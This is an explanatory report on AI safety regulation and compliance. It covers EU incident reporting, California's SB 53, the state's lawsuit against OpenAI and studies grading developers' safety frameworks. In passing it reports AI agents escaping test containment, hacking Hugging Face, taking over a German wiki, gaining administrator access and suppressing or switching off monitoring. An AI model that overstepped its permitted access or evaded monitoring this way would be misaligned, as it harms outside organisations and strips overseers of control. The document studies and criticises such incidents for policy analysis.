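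Regnier would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the takeover weeks before the public did.

OpenAI may not have had to report the incident at all. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit any part of the Act's definition. Hennis suggests that OpenAI reported anyway because it had just promised to disclose more, and because the Code says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission takes the same position on its reporting template, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A company therefore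 risks fairly little by reporting a doubtful case, and could look much worse if outsiders discover one it didn't report.

However, OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident involving RubyGems, a public library of code, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv notes that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it, so the lack of a report doesn't prove that OpenAI violated the Act.

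Hennis points out that the Code partly covers less serious events, because signatories are expected to learn from "near misses" as well as serious incidents. If a near miss suggests that the risk from a model is no longer acceptable, the developer must reassess its safety framework. It may also have to update the Model Report it sent to the AI Office. The Code could therefore have required OpenAI to act on the wiki takeover even if OpenAI didn't have to file an incident report.

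The AI Office acted before the legal questions were settled. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic its autumn requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' reporting. The wiki takeover and the Hugging Face attack happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers, so a case could depend partly on what OpenAI did, or failed to report, after that date.

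### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and testing, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data.

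This would fill a gap, because most of SB 53's public reporting begins when a developer releases a model, and the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. The definition also drops the requirement that somebody be hurt.

The proposed definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in but probably not the takeover of the German wiki. Anyone could edit the wiki, so the agents didn't need to get past its security or expose its secrets to fill it with messages. When OpenAI published its proposal, the public did not yet know about the takeover. The definition would also leave out attacks by agents on OpenAI's own computers, unless some other part of SB 53 applied.

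Critics suspected that the proposal served OpenAI's interests. The company had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune that costly monitoring rules could create a "moat" that protects established companies from new competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). He added that the new rules might still be necessary. OpenAI itself had warned Newsom a year earlier that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young ones often could not.

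The moat argument depends on who would have to comply. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so a monitoring duty limited to these companies would do little to keep out a start-up. It could still hurt a large rival that had spent less on security, but one purpose of the rule would be to make such companies spend more.

Pranav Dixit, a Business Insider writer, raised another suspicion, that OpenAI could advertise how capable its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Calvin was amused by OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 but welcomed its request, because many policymakers did not realise that a model can be dangerous before release. A company's motives don't make its proposal wrong, but they are a reason to read the proposed wording carefully.

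The request arrived in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether legislators had time to act on it. It appears they did not act. The AI laws that Newsom signed on 9 September covered auditors, not the monitoring of models during training. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, also hoped for a national law in early 2027 with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development.

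### California sues under general law

Criminal law fits this attack badly. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mostly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. OpenAI's staff intended to test hacking but, as far as anyone has shown, not to attack Hugging Face. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, told KQED that a foreign state that had done the same thing would probably be indicted under the Act.

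State attorneys general turned to civil law instead. In August a coalition of them demanded answers from OpenAI about the attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then opened a formal investigation. A year earlier, he had approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring in return for binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety (Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026)). California might therefore be able to enforce some of OpenAI's promises without SB 53.

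California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by handing over mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

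The title page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The civil penalties he seeks are those of the Unfair Competition Law, so he is not suing OpenAI directly for breaking SB 53. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, and a breach of another statute can count as unlawful.

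Bonta has practical reasons to prefer the older law, the Unfair Competition Law. Under SB 53, he would have to show that OpenAI broke a promise in its designated safety framework or misled people about catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could dispute which document and which risks counted. The older law covers misleading statements about security in general, wherever the company made them. It also lets a court order OpenAI to change its practices, which SB 53's penalties alone would not do.

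Bonta's main factual argument is that the attack was foreseeable. He says OpenAI knew that its models could hack and that they sometimes deceived people, yet it removed their safeguards, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs in the preceding weeks that they had escaped. OpenAI itself says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents accessed foreign government databases containing health information and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

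OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Radar Digital cautions that the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks on outsiders. The gap between the two figures makes OpenAI's public account of the problem look incomplete, which matters in a case about misleading the public. It does not prove that OpenAI illegally hid more than 50 incidents, because the company may not have had to disclose them.

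Bonta wants the court to:

- order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public;
- impose a civil penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law;
- make OpenAI return any money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the practices.

The penalties could be trivial or enormous, depending on how the court counts violations:

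**total penalty = $2,500 × number of violations × number of defendants**

If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties for the two defendants would total $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If it instead counted each customer OpenAI had misled, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. The court has discretion over how to count violations and would probably consider the harm. An order to change its practices is probably a more serious threat to OpenAI than the penalties.

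The outcome of the public-nuisance claim is harder to predict. A public nuisance interferes with a right that a whole community shares, as factory smoke does. California courts have applied the idea to dangerous products, as in a 2017 ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes. OpenAI can reply that its agents attacked particular organisations, not the general public. Bonta argues that any product relying on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk next time. That is a reasonable description of the danger, but a judge may want more evidence of harm to the public than the risk of another attack.

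OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the lawsuit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also pointed to OpenAI's published investigations and stronger safeguards, and promised to keep working with Bonta's office. His objection is a good argument for industry-wide rules, but it does not answer the charge of deception, which concerns what OpenAI told the public about its own safeguards.

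### How a safety promise becomes evidence of deception

Consumer law doesn't require a developer to test its models in a secure sandbox. But if a developer tells the public that it does, the statement has to be true. In OpenAI's case, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under close monitoring and in secure environments. Its Preparedness Framework called for robust, continuous monitoring.
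2. In practice, agents escaped and attacked another company, and OpenAI found out from the victim.
3. People and businesses care about security when they choose an AI product, so the assurances were likely to mislead them about something important.

This claim is much easier to win than an ordinary fraud claim, because Bonta does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on its statements.

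The second step is the most open to challenge, because a failure does not by itself make an earlier promise false. OpenAI can argue that it had real monitoring, which unusually capable agents evaded. Bonta would have a stronger case if internal records showed that staff knew about gaps while the company was assuring the public that its tests were secure. That helps explain why the two sides are fighting over the subpoena.

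As under SB 53, a precise promise is riskier for a company than a vague one. But a carefully worded statement can still mislead if it omits an important fact.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using similar powers nationally. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations, in an investigation that began in the summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

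The FTC doesn't need a statute on AI safety to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it often settles such cases with an order that lasts 20 years. If the company breaks the order, the FTC can seek penalties. A settlement could therefore turn a voluntary safety practice into a legal duty.

### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

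Private groups have asked for far more than Bonta has. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that they, too, rely on California's laws against unfair business practices. As evidence, they cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

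Bonta's case concerns allegedly false reassurances, whereas Public Citizen treats the companies' warnings as true and argues that it is unfair to carry on despite them. The companies can answer that warning about a risk while trying to reduce it is responsible. If the lawsuit succeeded, executives might also learn to keep their worries to themselves.

Unlike Bonta, Public Citizen must show that it lost money or property because of the practice it challenges, as the Unfair Competition Law requires of private plaintiffs. An organisation can sometimes meet this test by showing that it diverted resources to deal with the threat, but it must pass the test before a court considers the risks of AI. The remedy is also extraordinary, because a judge would have to stop research at five companies under a general ban on unfair business practices while legislators were still debating whether to allow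 that research and under what conditions. A narrower order, for example on how the companies contain dangerous tests, would be easier to justify.

### What OpenAI changed on its own

OpenAI began changing its practices before any court or regulator ordered it to. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. This type of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The Next Web reported that the largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI also paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the company as saying its new precautions had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

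The precautions included more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring, but they did not stop another research model from gaining limited internet access in September. According to Headwaters Wire, OpenAI announced on 25 September that it was pausing training of its most capable models, and it ended the pause on 1 October. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring.

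In November, OpenAI described its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to use inside the company, and again before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use.

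A central system can now stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. During the Hugging Face attack, the agents took an action about every 12 seconds on average, so a halt this fast would have let through about three more actions. But in July, OpenAI didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face got in touch, so better detection would have mattered more than a faster stop.

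Most of these measures go beyond what SB 53 requires, and OpenAI can withdraw them. California could enforce them if OpenAI added them to its SB 53 framework, and a court could if Bonta won an order requiring them.

On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). If OpenAI also lets the evaluators investigate how its staff respond when something goes wrong, they will be able to tell the public more than METR and Redwood could.

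## How well do developers keep their commitments?

Most leading developers have published the safety frameworks they promised, but outside reviewers rate these frameworks poorly. There is little systematic evidence on how closely companies follow them. Several groups have tried to measure compliance since 2024, but they measured different things, so a company can do well in one study and badly in another.

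OpenAI has promised to prepare a Safeguards Report before it releases a model such as the fictional Heron. Anyone can check that OpenAI has published a framework containing this promise, and an expert can read the framework and judge whether its requirements are strict enough. But only evidence from inside the company can show whether OpenAI wrote the report and whether its staff took it seriously. Researchers have therefore learned most about whether companies' frameworks exist, a fair amount about how good they are, and least about whether companies follow them.

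### The White House commitments

A year after the first companies signed the White House commitments, most were technically keeping most of them, though often weakly, according to Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. For example, the companies had promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws in their models. Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards, from their reward schemes, but the promise was so vague that they arguably still kept it.

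Wang and colleagues then checked the commitments more systematically. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words, and scored all 16 signatories on each. Two researchers independently made each of the 480 judgements. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date for evidence. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's business practices better. If so, part of that group's high score reflects things the companies would have done anyway. For instance, every signatory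 met the indicator for describing what its models can do, which also helps advertise them.

Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92% on the promise to make AI-generated sound and images recognisable as such, but those that made no such content automatically got full marks. The eight that made such content averaged 84%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average score was 17% if the software company Palantir scored 0%, as in Wang and colleagues' text, or 23% if it scored 100%, as in their table. Ten of the other fifteen companies scored zero, and none of the fifteen met all three indicators.

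The results probably understate what companies did. Wang and colleagues counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything. A zero therefore doesn't show that a company left its weights unprotected. For example, a company with an excellent programme for catching dishonest employees would score zero on that indicator if it had never mentioned the programme in public.

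The same rule could also inflate a company's score, because it excluded leaks and press reports. Transformer cites a Washington Post article that said OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week, but that article could not have affected OpenAI's score for red-teaming. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that undermined it. For example, they gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

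The scores are almost two years old. They don't cover anything the companies did after 2024, including the safety frameworks that Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia published in early 2025.

### Who published a safety framework

The frameworks promised in Seoul were due on 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) announced that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. Mistral had published nothing, whereas *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change, dates Meta's first framework to 3 February and xAI's first draft to 10 February.

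Few other companies have published a safety policy since. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, named twelve companies with a published policy, and Zhu counted the same twelve in September 2026. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories without one: Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, 01.AI and MiniMax. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recommended that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) publish a full framework.

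Mistral may have written a framework that the public can't see. It signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which a developer of a model with systemic risk must send its framework to the AI Office but doesn't have to publish it in full. Sending the framework only to the AI Office would satisfy the Code but not Mistral's promise in Seoul to publish one.

Of the twelve companies that published frameworks, seven have since issued at least one new version. According to Zhu's collection, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia have not, so their frameworks date from February 2025 or earlier.

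### How good the frameworks are

The twelve frameworks that developers published to meet their Seoul commitments had a median score of only 18% in the study by Stelling and colleagues. The study's 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions about them. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere came last with 8%.

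The frameworks were especially weak on unknown risks. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for committing to look for them, and the other three scored at most 10%. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

A company that copied the best existing practice on each point of governance would have scored 75%, but the median score was 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, internal auditors and board committees on risk, so AI companies could improve their governance a great deal without any scientific advance. A low score on stopping a model from escaping its developer's control is easier to excuse, because that is partly an unsolved research problem.

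Stelling and colleagues acknowledge their method's limits. They checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process would work, so a company could score well for setting a capability threshold even if the threshold was far too high. They also read only the frameworks, so a careful company could score below a careless one that had written a more detailed document. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write the framework that came third.

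Promises are also easier for some companies to make than for others. Companies outside the five leading developers had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. One explanation is that smaller developers have good ideas that the leaders could copy. Another is that a company whose models are nowhere near dangerous can promise strict safeguards without expecting to need them.

Many of these scores are for documents that no longer apply, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI have replaced the versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

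### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is much broader. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators in six areas. Their evidence, which ran up to 3 June 2026, came from public documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the experts disagreed.

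The table shows the overall grades and the grades for three of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
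| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

These grades reflect how responsibly the experts think each company behaves, which is different from whether it keeps its promises. The indicators include military work, user privacy and whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, so a company can lose marks for not doing something it never promised. Companies can also gain marks for things they didn't do themselves. For example, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- for safety frameworks although neither has published one, and the institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

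The institute does report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached a danger limit. Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks support this finding, since both companies replaced a clear instruction to stop with a conditional one.

The institute is not neutral. As Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out, it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and its panel includes several researchers who share its concerns. Different experts might have graded the same evidence more generously, particularly on existential safety, where the standard is disputed.

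Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights and let customers build in the safety controls they need. That is a reasonable objection to some of the grades for safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a framework.

The two sets of scores also differ on Meta. Stelling and colleagues scored it one percentage point above Google DeepMind, while the institute's experts scored it well below. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta credit for its framework's provisions on modelling threats and monitoring released models. The institute's experts also considered research, testing and whistleblower protection.

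### What companies disclose when they revise a framework

A company can be praised for publishing a framework and later change it. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested whether readers could learn about such changes from the companies' own announcements. The study covers twelve revisions by seven companies and 710 commitments (statements that the company will or may do something).

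Zhu compared each old version with its successor, commitment by commitment. A change was material if it affected one of six things: what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who was responsible, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a test result. Zhu then read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, and sorted each material change into one of three groups:

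- **Announced.** Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and its changelog said so.
- **Partially announced.** Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog mentioned only "adjusting the update cadence", so a reader couldn't tell whether the discussions would become more or less frequent.
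- **Silent.** OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. The next version made outside evaluation discretionary, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned it.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from the company's account of what changed. A partial announcement counts as silent on the strict reading but not on the lenient one.

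**strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%**

**lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%**

These figures come from the eight revisions for which the company published an account. The other four were by xAI, which published none. In the table, "weakened" includes commitments that the company removed or moved to another document.

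| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
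| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

Even a long explanation could leave out changes. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about its February 2026 revision and discussed at length the loss of the promise to pause, but never mentioned that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Companies that listed more separate changes tended to have lower silent rates, but eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

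The most complete form of disclosure is a redline, a copy of the document that marks every edit. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions, though not for the largest. Zhu treated these five as having no silent changes and left them out of the main calculation. This probably makes companies look only slightly worse, because such revisions can be minor. The one Zhu examined in full had only five material changes, and adding them would leave the strict rate at about 63%.

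Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. The share stays between 67% and 78% if any one company is left out. It excludes 173 new commitments, and would fall to 48% if each were counted as a strengthening. Neither percentage shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because some commitments matter more than others. Removing a promise to pause, for example, may outweigh adding a dozen promises about paperwork.

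Nor is every weakening a mistake. Anthropic's longer interval between tests, for example, was probably an improvement.

Companies were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies therefore mentioned the two kinds of change about equally often, but were more likely to be vague about weakenings. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research had referred to progress at twice the rate of 2020–2024. The company removed that figure and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

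Zhu doesn't conclude that companies were hiding anything. The staff who write a changelog may be more interested in the new safeguards they have designed. Either way, a reader who relies on the changelog gets too favourable a picture.

The coding is the study's main weakness. Anthropic is one of the companies studied, yet its Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did all the independent checks. Zhu was the only human coder, and also wrote the rules, settled the disputes and had a hypothesis to test. Zhu did publish the documents, the codes and the reasons for them, so readers can check any judgement they doubt.

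Two further Claude models, used as a check, often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had fully or only partially announced a change, and agreement fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Their coding would have lowered the strict rate in the sample they read from 58% to 52% or 55%. The lenient rate was less stable than the strict rate. As Zhu re-examined disputed cases, it fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%.

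The result also depends on what is counted. The strict rate is 49% if one counts only whether a whole section of a framework has changed. Nobody has made the same measurement in another industry, so we can't tell whether AI companies are unusually bad at keeping their commitments.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. California requires developers to justify material changes, and the EU's Code requires a changelog, but a company can satisfy either requirement with a general description. The rate of silent changes did not fall after California's rule took effect in January 2026, though there were too few revisions to tell much about the rule's effect.

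Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version number. Most of the differences were trivial, but one replacement, made by Meta in March 2025, narrowed the scope of its whole framework from models that would match or exceed the most capable ones available to only those that would exceed them.

### What outsiders cannot see

All these researchers worked from what companies chose to publish or tell them. Grant Fergusson of the privacy group EPIC told Transformer that even when a company claims to have done comprehensive red-teaming, "we don't actually know the results". Outsiders also can't normally see how well a company guards its weights, what its staff do with an unreleased model, or what its safety advisers recommended before the chief executive made a decision.

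Sometimes a company removes evidence that used to be public. Anthropic's compliance framework, the one California can enforce, has a changelog covering four versions. When Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had withdrawn the first three versions from its website, so readers could not check the changelog against them.

Most known breaches are easy to spot. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework promised to share test results, and anyone could see that the card was missing. A test skipped inside a company leaves no such public sign. Counting known breaches can therefore make an open company look worse than a secretive one. For example, the public knows that Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days late only because Anthropic disclosed it.

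Kept promises can be just as hard to see. If a company cancelled a training run because its framework required it, outsiders might never hear about it, and it wouldn't count in the company's favor in any of these studies. Many of the most important promises also apply only once a model becomes dangerous enough. A company whose models have never reached that point has not yet had to keep its promise to stop, so its record doesn't show whether it would.

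## Have binding rules changed what developers do?

Binding rules have changed which documents developers write and what they send to regulators. It is much harder to show that they have changed how companies test models, protect them or decide when to release them. Research on chemical plants gives some reason to expect an effect. Plants that American states required to write pollution prevention plans cut their pollution faster than other plants. But members of an industry programme without penalties improved no faster than non-members.

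### What would count as evidence

A rule has changed a developer's behaviour if, once the rule applied, the developer did something it would not otherwise have done. The change makes models safer only if it also affects testing, safeguards or release decisions. A company that describes its existing testing programme in a new document has complied with the law, but its models are no safer unless the document helps someone spot a problem.

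Suppose OpenAI had hired extra outside evaluators for a new model in September 2025, a month after the EU's duties began to apply. The AI Act might have been the reason, but so might the model being more dangerous than earlier ones, or a rival having done the same. An internal memo explaining the decision would help settle the question, as would a comparison with a similar company that the Act doesn't cover.

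The effect of any one rule is hard to isolate because only a few companies train frontier models, and most of them do business in both Europe and California. The deadlines were also close together. The Seoul promise was due in February 2025, the EU's duties started that August, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A company that rewrote its framework during that year could have been responding to any of them. Companies also prepare before a law takes effect, so comparing their behaviour just before and just after the deadline would miss the early changes.

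California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, as "an industry best practice" (quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of legal rules and real cases). The law would therefore have seemed to work for those companies from its first day, even if it had changed nothing they did.

Crediting a programme with its members' improvements can be misleading. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* describes a US government programme for metal-finishing firms that began in 1998. More than 300 firms joined and could show that they had cut their environmental impact since 1992, but many of the improvements came before the programme began.

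Even for pollution, which governments have measured for decades, researchers often lack the data to judge a rule afterwards. *Retrospective analyses are hard*, a study of American rules on toxic air pollutants, finds that most such research has depended on a suitable dataset happening to exist. Nobody publishes a yearly figure for how dangerous each AI model is. The best evidence that a law changed what developers do is therefore often a detail that can't easily be explained without it, such as a company readopting a requirement it had dropped.

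### What companies publish and report

The clearest effect is on the training-data summaries that the AI Act requires. The AI Office published its template for them on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began to apply, so no developer could have been using it before the law prompted it. Some developers have since published summaries, which *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) set out to evaluate. Companies would probably have disclosed less without the law, since research cited by Zhu found that developers' transparency was declining after an initial improvement. But the Commission's letters to more than 30 companies in August 2026 showed that the effect was far from complete.

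The EU's duties and SB 53 do not seem to have led any company to publish its first safety framework. In September 2026, Zhu found published frameworks only from the twelve companies that already had one by early 2025. By contrast, six companies published their first frameworks around the voluntary Seoul deadline in early 2025, though some of them may have expected legislation to follow. Zhu's count would miss a framework that a company sent only to the AI Office, as Mistral may have done.

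The laws led companies that already had a framework to publish additional documents. Anthropic published its compliance framework 13 days before SB 53 took effect, and its section on updates follows the statute's wording almost exactly, according to Zhu. OpenAI published a separate framework for legal compliance in May 2026.

xAI rewrote its existing framework at the end of December 2025 and presented the result as complying with California's law. Zhu found nine material changes in that revision, of which five added commitments, three strengthened them and one weakened them. That was a better balance than in any other xAI revision, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. Six months later, xAI revised the document again. This time it weakened, removed or relocated 24 commitments, strengthened ten and added ten.

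OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is better evidence that a law changed a framework's contents. In 2025 the company dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework, which shows what it did when it was free to choose. A year later it included harmful manipulation, which the EU's Code covers, in its compliance framework. But that framework has no risk tiers for manipulation, so it is unclear what a worrying test result would oblige the company to do.

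Developers have also begun reporting incidents to the AI Office. OpenAI reported its agents' takeover of a German wiki, although it may not have had to. Without the AI Act, it would have had no such report to file, but it might still have told the public.

The AI Act has had little visible effect beyond the largest companies. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched Hugging Face, where developers had posted more than 4.2 million "cards" describing models, datasets and applications. The search also covered discussions and the notes that developers attach to changes. After removing false matches and material in other languages, the researchers had 1,568 records that mentioned the Act. Even if all of these were cards, only about one card in 2,700 would mention it.

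The statements about compliance mostly said who was responsible, such as the model's users, and gave little detail on how anyone had complied. Some developers wrote that the Act did not apply because their model was not general-purpose. Many people on Hugging Face probably have no obligations under the rules for general-purpose models, and a developer can comply without mentioning the Act, so the small number of statements does not prove widespread lawbreaking. But the study gives little sign that the law has changed how most people share models.

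### Did companies explain their revisions better?

SB 53 requires a large developer to justify material changes to its framework. If the rule made revisions easier to follow, the share of changes that companies failed to identify clearly should have fallen after 1 January 2026. Zhu found that it rose:

| | Revisions | Material changes | Not clearly identified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 January 2026 | 3 | 153 | 92 | 60% |
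| After 1 January 2026 | 5 | 239 | 160 | 67% |

This does not show that the law made companies less open, and Zhu makes no causal claim. The two groups contain different companies, and there are only eight revisions. There are 56 ways to divide eight revisions into groups of three and five. With Zhu's counts, 21 of them give a gap at least as large as the real one, so chance could easily explain the gap.

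Of the only two companies that appear in both periods, Anthropic's share rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. SB 53 may also be poorly suited to changing this figure, since a developer can comply by giving a general justification.

The table leaves out xAI, which published no account of any revision for Zhu to assess. Counting all of its changes as unidentified makes the shares 69% before and 72% after. xAI's June 2026 revision made 44 material changes when SB 53's duty to give reasons for such changes was already in force, so the lack of any account is harder to excuse than a vague changelog. xAI could argue that the changes were not "material" in the legal sense, or that it gave its reasons somewhere Zhu did not look. If neither is true, the binding rule had no effect in this case.

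### Testing, safeguards and release decisions

Several of the best-documented safety measures have explanations other than the new laws. Bengio and colleagues say several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because of the results of biology tests. Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards in May 2025, before the EU's duties applied and before California passed SB 53. It also voluntarily paused releases of new advanced models in November 2026.

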